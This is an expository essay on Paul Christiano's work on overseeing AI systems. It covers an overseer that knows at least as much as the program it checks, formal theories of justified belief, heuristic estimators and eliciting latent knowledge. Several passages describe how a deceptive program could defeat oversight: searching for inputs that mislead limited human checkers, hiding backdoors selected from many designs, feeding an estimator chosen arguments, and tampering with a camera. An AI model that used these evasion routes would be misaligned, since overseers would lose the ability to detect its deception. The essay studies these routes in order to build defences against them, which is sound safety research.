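Two evaluators can disagree about a question and still both trust A. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of a backdoor, another thinks there is a 70% chance, and both think that A inspects circuits thoroughly. Once A reports, they will both adopt its answer. They will keep disagreeing only if they expect A to make different errors.

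Christiano expects disagreements of this kind between a company's engineers and its users. The engineers may believe that their AI serves the users' interests reasonably well, and users with different beliefs may disagree. Suppose a software update is worth $5 to each user, but losing their data would cost them $100. A puts the chance of losing data at 1%. The engineers trust A and expect the update to benefit each user by $4. The users remember earlier updates and put the chance at 10%, so each expects to lose $5.

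Christiano thinks this is the usual situation when engineers build a product, however good their intentions. The engineers could also decide that serving the users' interests includes deferring to the users' beliefs, and so hold the update back. But they would have to use their own judgement to decide which of those beliefs deserved deference. Christiano accepts that such evaluations "eventually … do need to bottom out somewhere".

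If the users' estimate of 10% rests on facts about earlier updates, they can give those facts to A and the engineers. If the two groups differ only in how far they trust software, there may be no fact to pass on. In that case, the engineers' trust in A shows that they are acting in good faith, but it gives the users, who stand to lose the data, no reason of their own to accept the update.

### An evaluator who knows less on purpose

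Some of the systems Christiano has in mind would restrict what their human members can read. A person who receives arbitrarily complicated inputs is likely to behave badly on some of them, and a deceptive program could look for those inputs. Short, simple messages are safer, but they prevent people from using knowledge and skills that apply only to larger inputs. An answerer built from people under these limits will not know everything an ordinary person knows, so it cannot dominate C from an ordinary person's standpoint.

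One could instead judge it from the standpoint of an evaluator with the same limits. But then one must show that this standpoint is good enough, and Christiano saw that he risked assuming what he needed to prove. He thought the approach was "probably OK", though subtle.

A commenter objected that people should not, by default, trust a standpoint less informed than their own. If a poorly informed evaluator does not expect C to trick A, the evaluator may be unable to see the trick. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect good results from an AI if you knew little chemistry. He thinks you should be pretty happy with that. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that you could have predicted from the chemistry you know, but overall you should not expect a safety problem.

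How reassuring this is depends on whether C can choose its plans. Suppose 2% of its plans involve chemistry and all of these end badly, while 1% of the others do. The overall risk is about 3%, so an evaluator who knows no chemistry and expects 1% is off by only about two percentage points. But if C chooses plans to cause harm and knows that the evaluator can't assess chemistry, all of its plans may involve chemistry and end badly.

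Information about the two programs' beliefs can make up for part of an evaluator's ignorance. An evaluator that knows no chemistry can still learn that C expects a plan to release a poisonous gas and that A does not. It must then judge which to believe, which doesn't take much chemistry but does require a sound idea of when A goes wrong.

Christiano was not satisfied with this solution either. He felt that a good definition would let people say directly that they expected an AI to do well, without appealing to the standpoint of someone who knew less. He did see one use for limited standpoints. Any proof of such a statement would probably have to start from one, because nobody could write everything they know into it.

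### One deceiver among many programs

An evaluator may rightly trust A over each program in a large group and still be in danger from the one somebody picks. Suppose a million programs each propose a design, and each design has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a working backdoor that A misses through bad luck. An engineer who takes a design at random has a one-in-a-million risk of getting one of these. But if someone tries to break into all the designs A has approved and then offers the engineer one where the attack worked, if there is one, the risk rises to about 63%, the chance that the group contains at least one such design.

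Christiano's remedy is to apply the test to the whole process, including the selection. A then has to match the computation that generates a million designs, attacks them and keeps a winner. A single program was right about the backdoor only by luck, but the process's choice depends on which backdoors work, so an observer can reasonably ascribe to it the belief that the chosen design has a working backdoor. A must know this too, or at least the evaluator must expect A to know it.

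The remedy can require far more resources than running one of the programs. If A needs twice the resources of whatever it oversees, overseeing the process takes about two million times the resources of one program. Training a neural network is also a long selection among possible networks. As with the lookup table in *Nuances with ascription universality*, developers therefore cannot avoid the problem by examining only the finished program.

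Selection can also take place partly outside any computer. Attackers may try thousands of tricks on machines already in use and tell each other which ones succeed. Those attempts are then part of the process that finds the best trick, and A can know as much as the attackers only if it receives the results.

A may contain a selection process. One candidate for A is HCH, an idealised hierarchy of people who consult copies of themselves. The Alignment Newsletter describes Christiano's concern that in a hierarchy of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the selection of which ideas spread would be stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans. A harmful pattern of reasoning could spread even if every member meant well.

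His proposed safeguard has the hierarchy look for the best argument that a piece of its own work is harmful, then decide whether to reject the work in light of that argument. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose an unprotected computation goes wrong 0.1% of the time, and each check, which needs a larger hierarchy, goes wrong 1% of the time. If the checks fail independently, two or more will fail only about 0.03% of the time. But a deceptive computation might find an input that nearly always misleads the people doing the checking, and then all three checks are likely to fail together.

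## Could justified belief be defined without an evaluator?

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano called his definition's dependence on an evaluator an "artifact" of his strategy. He hoped that a better definition would avoid it, probably by stating directly what makes a belief justified. He thought such a definition would probably also help in showing that a given answerer meets the standard, and might even be necessary for that. But he saw no obvious way to start, and he did not think philosophers had made enough progress on similar problems.

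A definition without an evaluator would have to make the same distinctions the evaluator makes. It should count the dividing program's answer that 113,327 is prime as justified and reject the constant program's, although both answers are true. It should also count a well-reasoned belief as justified even if it is wrong. Logicians and computer scientists have developed several formal theories of knowledge and rational estimation that can each be tested against these requirements.

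### Ruling out possibilities

Computer science has a standard definition of knowledge that mentions no evaluator. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set it out in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). The definition starts with every state that a program and its surroundings could be in. The program cannot tell two states apart if its memory would be the same in both. It *knows* a claim if the claim is true in every state that it cannot tell apart from the actual one.

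For example, a program that has learned only that a die shows an odd number cannot rule out 1, 3 or 5. It knows that the number is not 4, but it does not know that the number is 3. The definition is useful for analysing networks. If computers send acknowledgements only after receiving a message, a computer that gets an acknowledgement knows that its message arrived.

A therefore knows at least as much as C if A can rule out every state that C can. Learning a new fact about the die can only rule out more states, so it never reduces what a program knows about the die. But learning whether the number is odd or even can move a program's credence away from the truth.

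The definition fails for mathematics. There is no possible state in which 113,327 is composite, so by the definition every program knows that it is prime, including one that only adds numbers. Every program also knows everything else that follows from its data, which is called *logical omniscience*. Two programs with the same data then have the same knowledge, even if one has worked out more than the other. Adding impossible states in which 113,327 is composite doesn't help, because one would then have to say which programs have ruled those states out, which was the original question.

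Someone also has to list the states. If an engineer lists only designs without a backdoor, every program in the model "knows" that there is no backdoor. The person who writes the model therefore takes over part of the evaluator's role.

### Working out the answer

Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge* in 1994 to deal with omniscience. Each program gets an algorithm that takes a claim and the program's data and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know". The program algorithmically knows a claim if its algorithm answers "yes". An adding program with no test for primes would answer "don't know" to the claim that 113,327 is prime, so it no longer counts as knowing it.

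However, the constant program still answers "yes". Requiring the algorithm to be *sound*, meaning that it never gives a wrong "yes" or "no", excludes this program because it also calls 113,325 prime. The dividing program is sound, but so is the stored-answer program, which has an entry only for 113,327. Its one answer is true, and it answers "don't know" for every other number. Soundness doesn't depend on whether the programmer calculated that entry or guessed it.

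Soundness is also too strict for most useful programs, which sometimes make mistakes. Halpern and Riccardo Pucella later extended the theory to algorithms that use random choices, such as some fast tests for primes, and measured how much evidence an answer provides. In one of these tests, a prime passes every round, while a composite number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round. A prime is therefore at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as a composite number to pass ten rounds.

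That figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, because the chances come from the program's own random choices. But it measures only the strength of the evidence. Suppose composite numbers pass as often as the limit allows. If about 9% of the numbers that people enter are prime, a number that passes ten rounds is almost certainly prime. If only one in a billion is prime, the probability that a number passing ten rounds is prime is only about 0.1%. So someone still has to supply the starting credence. The measure also doesn't apply to the dividing program, which makes no random choices.

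### Writing down the reasons

Sergei Artemov developed justification logic from a logic of mathematical proofs. Its formulas include reasons, so *t*:P means that *t* is a justification for the claim P. If *s* justifies "P implies Q" and *t* justifies P, then their combination, *s*·*t*, justifies Q. A program doesn't automatically have a justification for everything that follows from its beliefs, because it has to assemble each one.

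This distinguishes the primality programs well. A justification for "113,327 is prime" can combine the 67 remainders with the theorem that shows they are sufficient. The dividing program calculates those remainders, but nothing in the constant program corresponds to them.

However, the logic describes how reasons combine and lets the user choose the basic ones. A superstitious user could enter a basic justification for "all numbers ending in 327 are prime", and the rules would then produce a justification for the constant program's answer. The rules make it easy to find the assumption an argument depends on, but they don't show whether that assumption is any good.

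### A paradox of justified belief

A general definition would also let a program consider whether its own beliefs are justified, which can lead to a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published such a paradox for knowledge in 1960, and Richmond Thomason later showed that belief has a similar problem even though beliefs can be false.

Let J be the sentence "This program has no justified belief in J." Suppose that the program:

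- is justified in believing whatever follows from its justified beliefs;
- is justified in believing that its justified beliefs are true;
- is justified in believing that it has a justified belief, whenever it has one.

The program can reason that if it had a justified belief in J, J would be true. But if J were true, it would have no such belief. So it concludes that it has no justified belief in J, which is J itself. The program has reached J by good reasoning, so it has a justified belief in J. By the last assumption, it is also justified in believing that it has one. It is therefore justified in believing both that it has a justified belief in J and that it does not.

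At least one of the assumptions must be dropped. Mathematical proof systems drop the assumption about truth, because no consistent system of ordinary strength can prove that everything it proves is true. But a program that could not trust its own justified beliefs would be an odd choice of overseer. Probabilities allow a compromise, because a reasoner can approximately trust its credences without being able to state them exactly.

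### Credences that nobody can exploit

The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues are an example of this compromise. A logical inductor is defined by the condition that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. This condition does not depend on any particular person's beliefs, and it allows the inductor to make mistakes.

A logical inductor also approximately satisfies the troublesome assumption about truth, because it trusts its own later credences. The evaluator is an earlier stage of the same program, so no outsider has to decide whether the later beliefs are better.

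However, the condition is seriously incomplete as a definition of justified belief. It applies only to an endless series of credences, so it never determines whether a belief on a particular day is justified. Suppose someone edits a logical inductor so that for its first million days it gives a credence of 0.99 to the false claim that 113,327 is composite. Bettors can win only a finite amount in that time, so the edited program still meets the condition.

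The gap matters to an overseer, who may care about a single design. Suppose A assigns a 1% probability to a design having a backdoor, when C knows that it has one. A bettor with C's information could buy 100 tickets from A at one cent each, with each paying $1 if there is a backdoor, and collect $100. The condition allows a single large mistake like this because it excludes only mistakes that let someone keep winning without limit. An attacker may have used the backdoor before such a pattern appears.

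Logical inductors also learn mainly from past success. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that a logical inductor would not revise its credence in a conjecture just because someone noticed a good argument for it. It would first have to see arguments of that type succeed many times. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a procedure that could respond to the argument itself.

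### Estimates that depend on arguments

A proof checker takes a claim and a supposed proof, and accepts the claim only if the proof is valid. A *heuristic estimator* instead takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and always gives a best guess. It gives a default guess with no arguments, and can change its guess whenever someone adds one.

If someone found a good heuristic estimator, we could call a belief justified, relative to a set of arguments, when it matches the estimator's output. Two people who gave the estimator the same arguments would get the same answer, whatever they believed themselves. We could then ask whether A had taken into account every argument in C's work.

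The main idea is the *presumption of independence*. With no known connection between two events, the estimator multiplies their probabilities to estimate how often both happen. It corrects the estimate when it is given an argument that they are connected.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A number near *x* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *x* and *x* + 2 are independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *x*)². The paper discusses the general formula, but the figures below come from a separate calculation, which adds up 1/(ln *x*)² for numbers up to one million and then applies corrections one at a time.

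| Arguments considered | Estimated number of pairs | Difference from the true count of 8,169 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence only | 6,247 | −1,922 |
| Also divisibility by 2 | 12,494 | +4,325 |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 9,370 | +1,201 |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 8,785 | +616 |
| Also divisibility by 7 | 8,541 | +372 |
| Also divisibility by all larger primes | 8,248 | +79 |

The correction for 2 doubles the estimate. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number chosen at random. The correction for 3 multiplies the estimate by 3/4. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, *x* + 2 is divisible by 3. So about half the time *x* + 2 is not divisible by 3, compared with two thirds of the time for a random number, and (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4.

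The argument about divisibility by 2 is sound, but it more than doubles the error. An estimate that left it out would be more accurate, but only because it also left out the divisibility arguments that lower the estimate. A cruder version of the starting estimate uses the probability at one million for the whole range and gives 5,239 pairs. Applying the argument doubles this to 10,478, which is closer to the true count. So the same sound argument can improve one estimate and worsen another, depending on what else each leaves out.

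For this reason, Christiano and colleagues do not require each new argument to improve the estimate. A definition of justified belief also has to allow arguments that don't improve it, or the definition would fail in the same way the truth test did.

### When a better argument comes along

An estimator can assign a probability of 1 to a false claim. Suppose it considers the pairs *x* and *x* + 1, again assuming independence. It will estimate as many prime pairs as before and give a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate accounted for chance in how primes are distributed, but not for the possibility of an argument that had not yet been considered.

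The equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ is a less obvious case. Treating cubes as randomly scattered suggests that the equation almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which should happen about 5% of the time if the estimate is right. Further analysis shows that any large solution must come from a smaller one, so the absence of small solutions rules out all the others and lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

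The estimator's first answer may well have been justified relative to the arguments it had. But an overseer also needs to know whether A has the relevant arguments. If C knew that one of any two consecutive numbers is even and A did not, A's confident answer would be justified relative to A's arguments but useless to anyone who relied on it.

It is hard to measure how often this kind of reasoning works. Christiano and colleagues sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on independence for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged the arguments themselves and had no formal rule for rejecting bad ones.

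### Why nobody has a good estimator yet

Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. A proof that a quantity is at least 0 should be able to keep the estimate from falling below 0. Repeating or rearranging arguments, or adding an irrelevant one, should not change the estimate. The estimator should also presume that quantities are independent when nothing suggests a connection. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties.

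A simple attempt at such a definition gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits on a quantity, and guesses the midpoint. Let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product *ab* lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2. It does the same for *a*(1 − *b*), (1 − *a*)*b* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). These four guesses add up to 2, but exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so the real total is 1.

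An estimator could also be good only at its test cases. Its designer could make it pass any fixed list of examples by writing in the expected answers, as with the program whose only instruction is to output 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep some examples private. This practical safeguard helps people choose between estimators, but it doesn't define what makes one reasonable.

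Another difficulty is that someone can mislead the estimator by choosing which valid arguments to show it. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, of which 50 are +1 and 50 are −1. With no arguments, the estimator guesses 0 for each term and so 0 for the total, which is correct. If someone who wants a high answer then shows it valid calculations of only the 50 positive terms, its estimate rises to 50.

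A proposal called surprise accounting would penalise an argument for each calculation it contains. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, this would help people search for better arguments, but it would not stop an estimator from being misled by the ones it received. The estimator removes the evaluator's opinions from the calculation, but somebody still has to choose what goes into it. The risk of being misled matters for supervision because C may be able to influence which arguments A sees.

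Even a perfect estimator of this kind might cover only part of justified belief. Christiano and colleagues want to isolate deductive reasoning, which predicts what a program will do from its structure. If a program gives the same output on 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence about the next input, but it does not show why the program behaves that way. They set such evidence aside because they doubt that one simple theory can cover all reasoning about uncertain quantities. But much of what people know about trained AI systems comes from the systems' past results, so a definition for overseers would need to cover that evidence too. Logical inductors are better at learning from the past, though their guarantees hold only in the long run.

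### Errors that cannot be predicted

The 2024 paper looks for a further property that would identify good estimators. Its informal principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could calculate that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

One example uses the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator assigns each an expected value of 4.5, so it estimates 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are proved, the estimate is 78, the true sum. The first proof moved the estimate slightly away from the truth, but nobody could have predicted that without calculating the digits.

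The *subjective* form of the principle is the pair of conditions that resemble dominance, except that the estimator itself, given fewer arguments, replaces the evaluator. The simpler condition requires the estimator's present answer to equal its guess about the answer it would give if better informed. The other, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's estimates of other quantities not help it predict the error.

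But an estimator might satisfy the simpler condition without good reasoning. It could check whether a question is about its own later answer and, if so, repeat its present answer. Both conditions are also hard to use when searching for an estimator, because even the simpler one requires the estimator to make estimates about its own code.

The *objective* form avoids self-reference by checking an estimator's actual errors over a chosen probability distribution of problems. The errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with certain known facts. Suppose each problem is to calculate 2*c* + 3*d*, where *c* and *d* are independent random numbers that average 0. An estimator that always answers 3*d* is right on average, but its error is 2*c*, which anyone who knows *c* can predict.

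*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* finds that this form conflicts with good sense even in fairly simple problems. One concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. Calculating it exactly is extremely slow for large tables, but one can estimate it quickly from the row totals, the column totals or the total of the whole table.

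Combining the three estimates by linear regression makes the errors uncorrelated with each of them. But the combined estimate can be negative even when the table has no negative numbers, and the permanent of such a table is never below 0. For example, the estimate is negative for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent is 0. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-table estimate. It never goes below 0 for tables without negative numbers, but it fails the accuracy condition.

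In another problem, finding the best linear combination of two estimates is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. The paper's deepest objection, however, is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, which is also a problem for average accuracy. The paper concludes that accuracy cannot adequately replace the subjective conditions, and that no known property captures the principle satisfactorily.

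### A narrow success in 2026

More recently, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made progress on a case where the problem specifies the distribution. The task is to take the weights of a simple layered neural network, which were chosen at random, and estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs.

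Wu and colleagues instead calculate how the spread of possible values changes from one layer to the next. They track averages, how pairs of values vary together, and more complicated relationships that show how far the values depart from a bell curve. Their method builds on one that the 2022 paper described as inadequate as a general estimator. Tracking more relationships improves the estimate but takes more calculation.

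In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes more computing time than one version of the method, by a factor that grows with the network's width. The proof covers a mathematically convenient class of networks and sufficiently small errors.

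The advantage was larger for rare events. Estimating a one-in-a-billion behaviour by sampling would require running a network billions of times. An overseer may care most about behaviour this rare, so analysing the network's structure could provide information that a track record cannot.

However, these results do not define a good estimate in general. Wu and colleagues measured success by the average squared error over random weights, drawn from a distribution that the problem specifies. Training gives a network's weights a structure that random weights lack, and no single distribution describes all the ways this can happen. The presumptions that work for random networks may therefore miss the connections that matter in trained ones.

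### Finding out what a model knows without defining knowledge

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano, Cotra and Xu approaches the missing definition differently. It assumes that the predictor in the vault has some internal trace of the tampering and that, at least in simple cases, one can translate this trace into terms people understand.

The report often uses the example of a predictor and a person who both reason with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which probabilities link one variable to another. The predictor's knowledge is then roughly the set of probabilities it has computed for its own variables. An honest reporter would match those variables to the person's, so that the pattern representing a missing diamond produces the answer "the diamond is gone".

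One clear case like this is enough to expose a faulty reporter without a general definition of knowledge. But a guarantee that a reporter always reveals what the predictor knows would have to cover unclear cases too. For example, the predictor might have stored every fact needed to identify the thief but never put them together. Whether it knows who the thief is then depends on how much of the reasoning the reporter may add.

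The report also doesn't need a definition of justification, because an honest reporter should pass on the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly concludes that the diamond is gone, the reporter should say it is gone. People would have to rely on the predictor's record of good forecasts, or other evidence, to decide whether to believe it. An overseer that could read all of C's beliefs in this way would still have to decide which of them to accept.

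Heuristic estimators might make it unnecessary to ask what the predictor knows. The 2024 paper describes *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model performs well for a different reason than usual. Engineers would find arguments that explain why the predictor's forecasts are normally good, then check whether the same arguments explain a new forecast. In the vault, footage of a diamond normally matches the forecast because the diamond is there. If the forecast now succeeds because someone has tampered with the camera, the usual explanation should fail. The engineers could then investigate without knowing how the predictor represents tampering.

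This would replace a definition of knowledge with a formal account of what counts as the reason for a result, and nobody has yet found such an account. An unusual reason can also be harmless. If the owner installs new lights, the predictor may calculate the footage in an unfamiliar way even though the diamond is still in its place.
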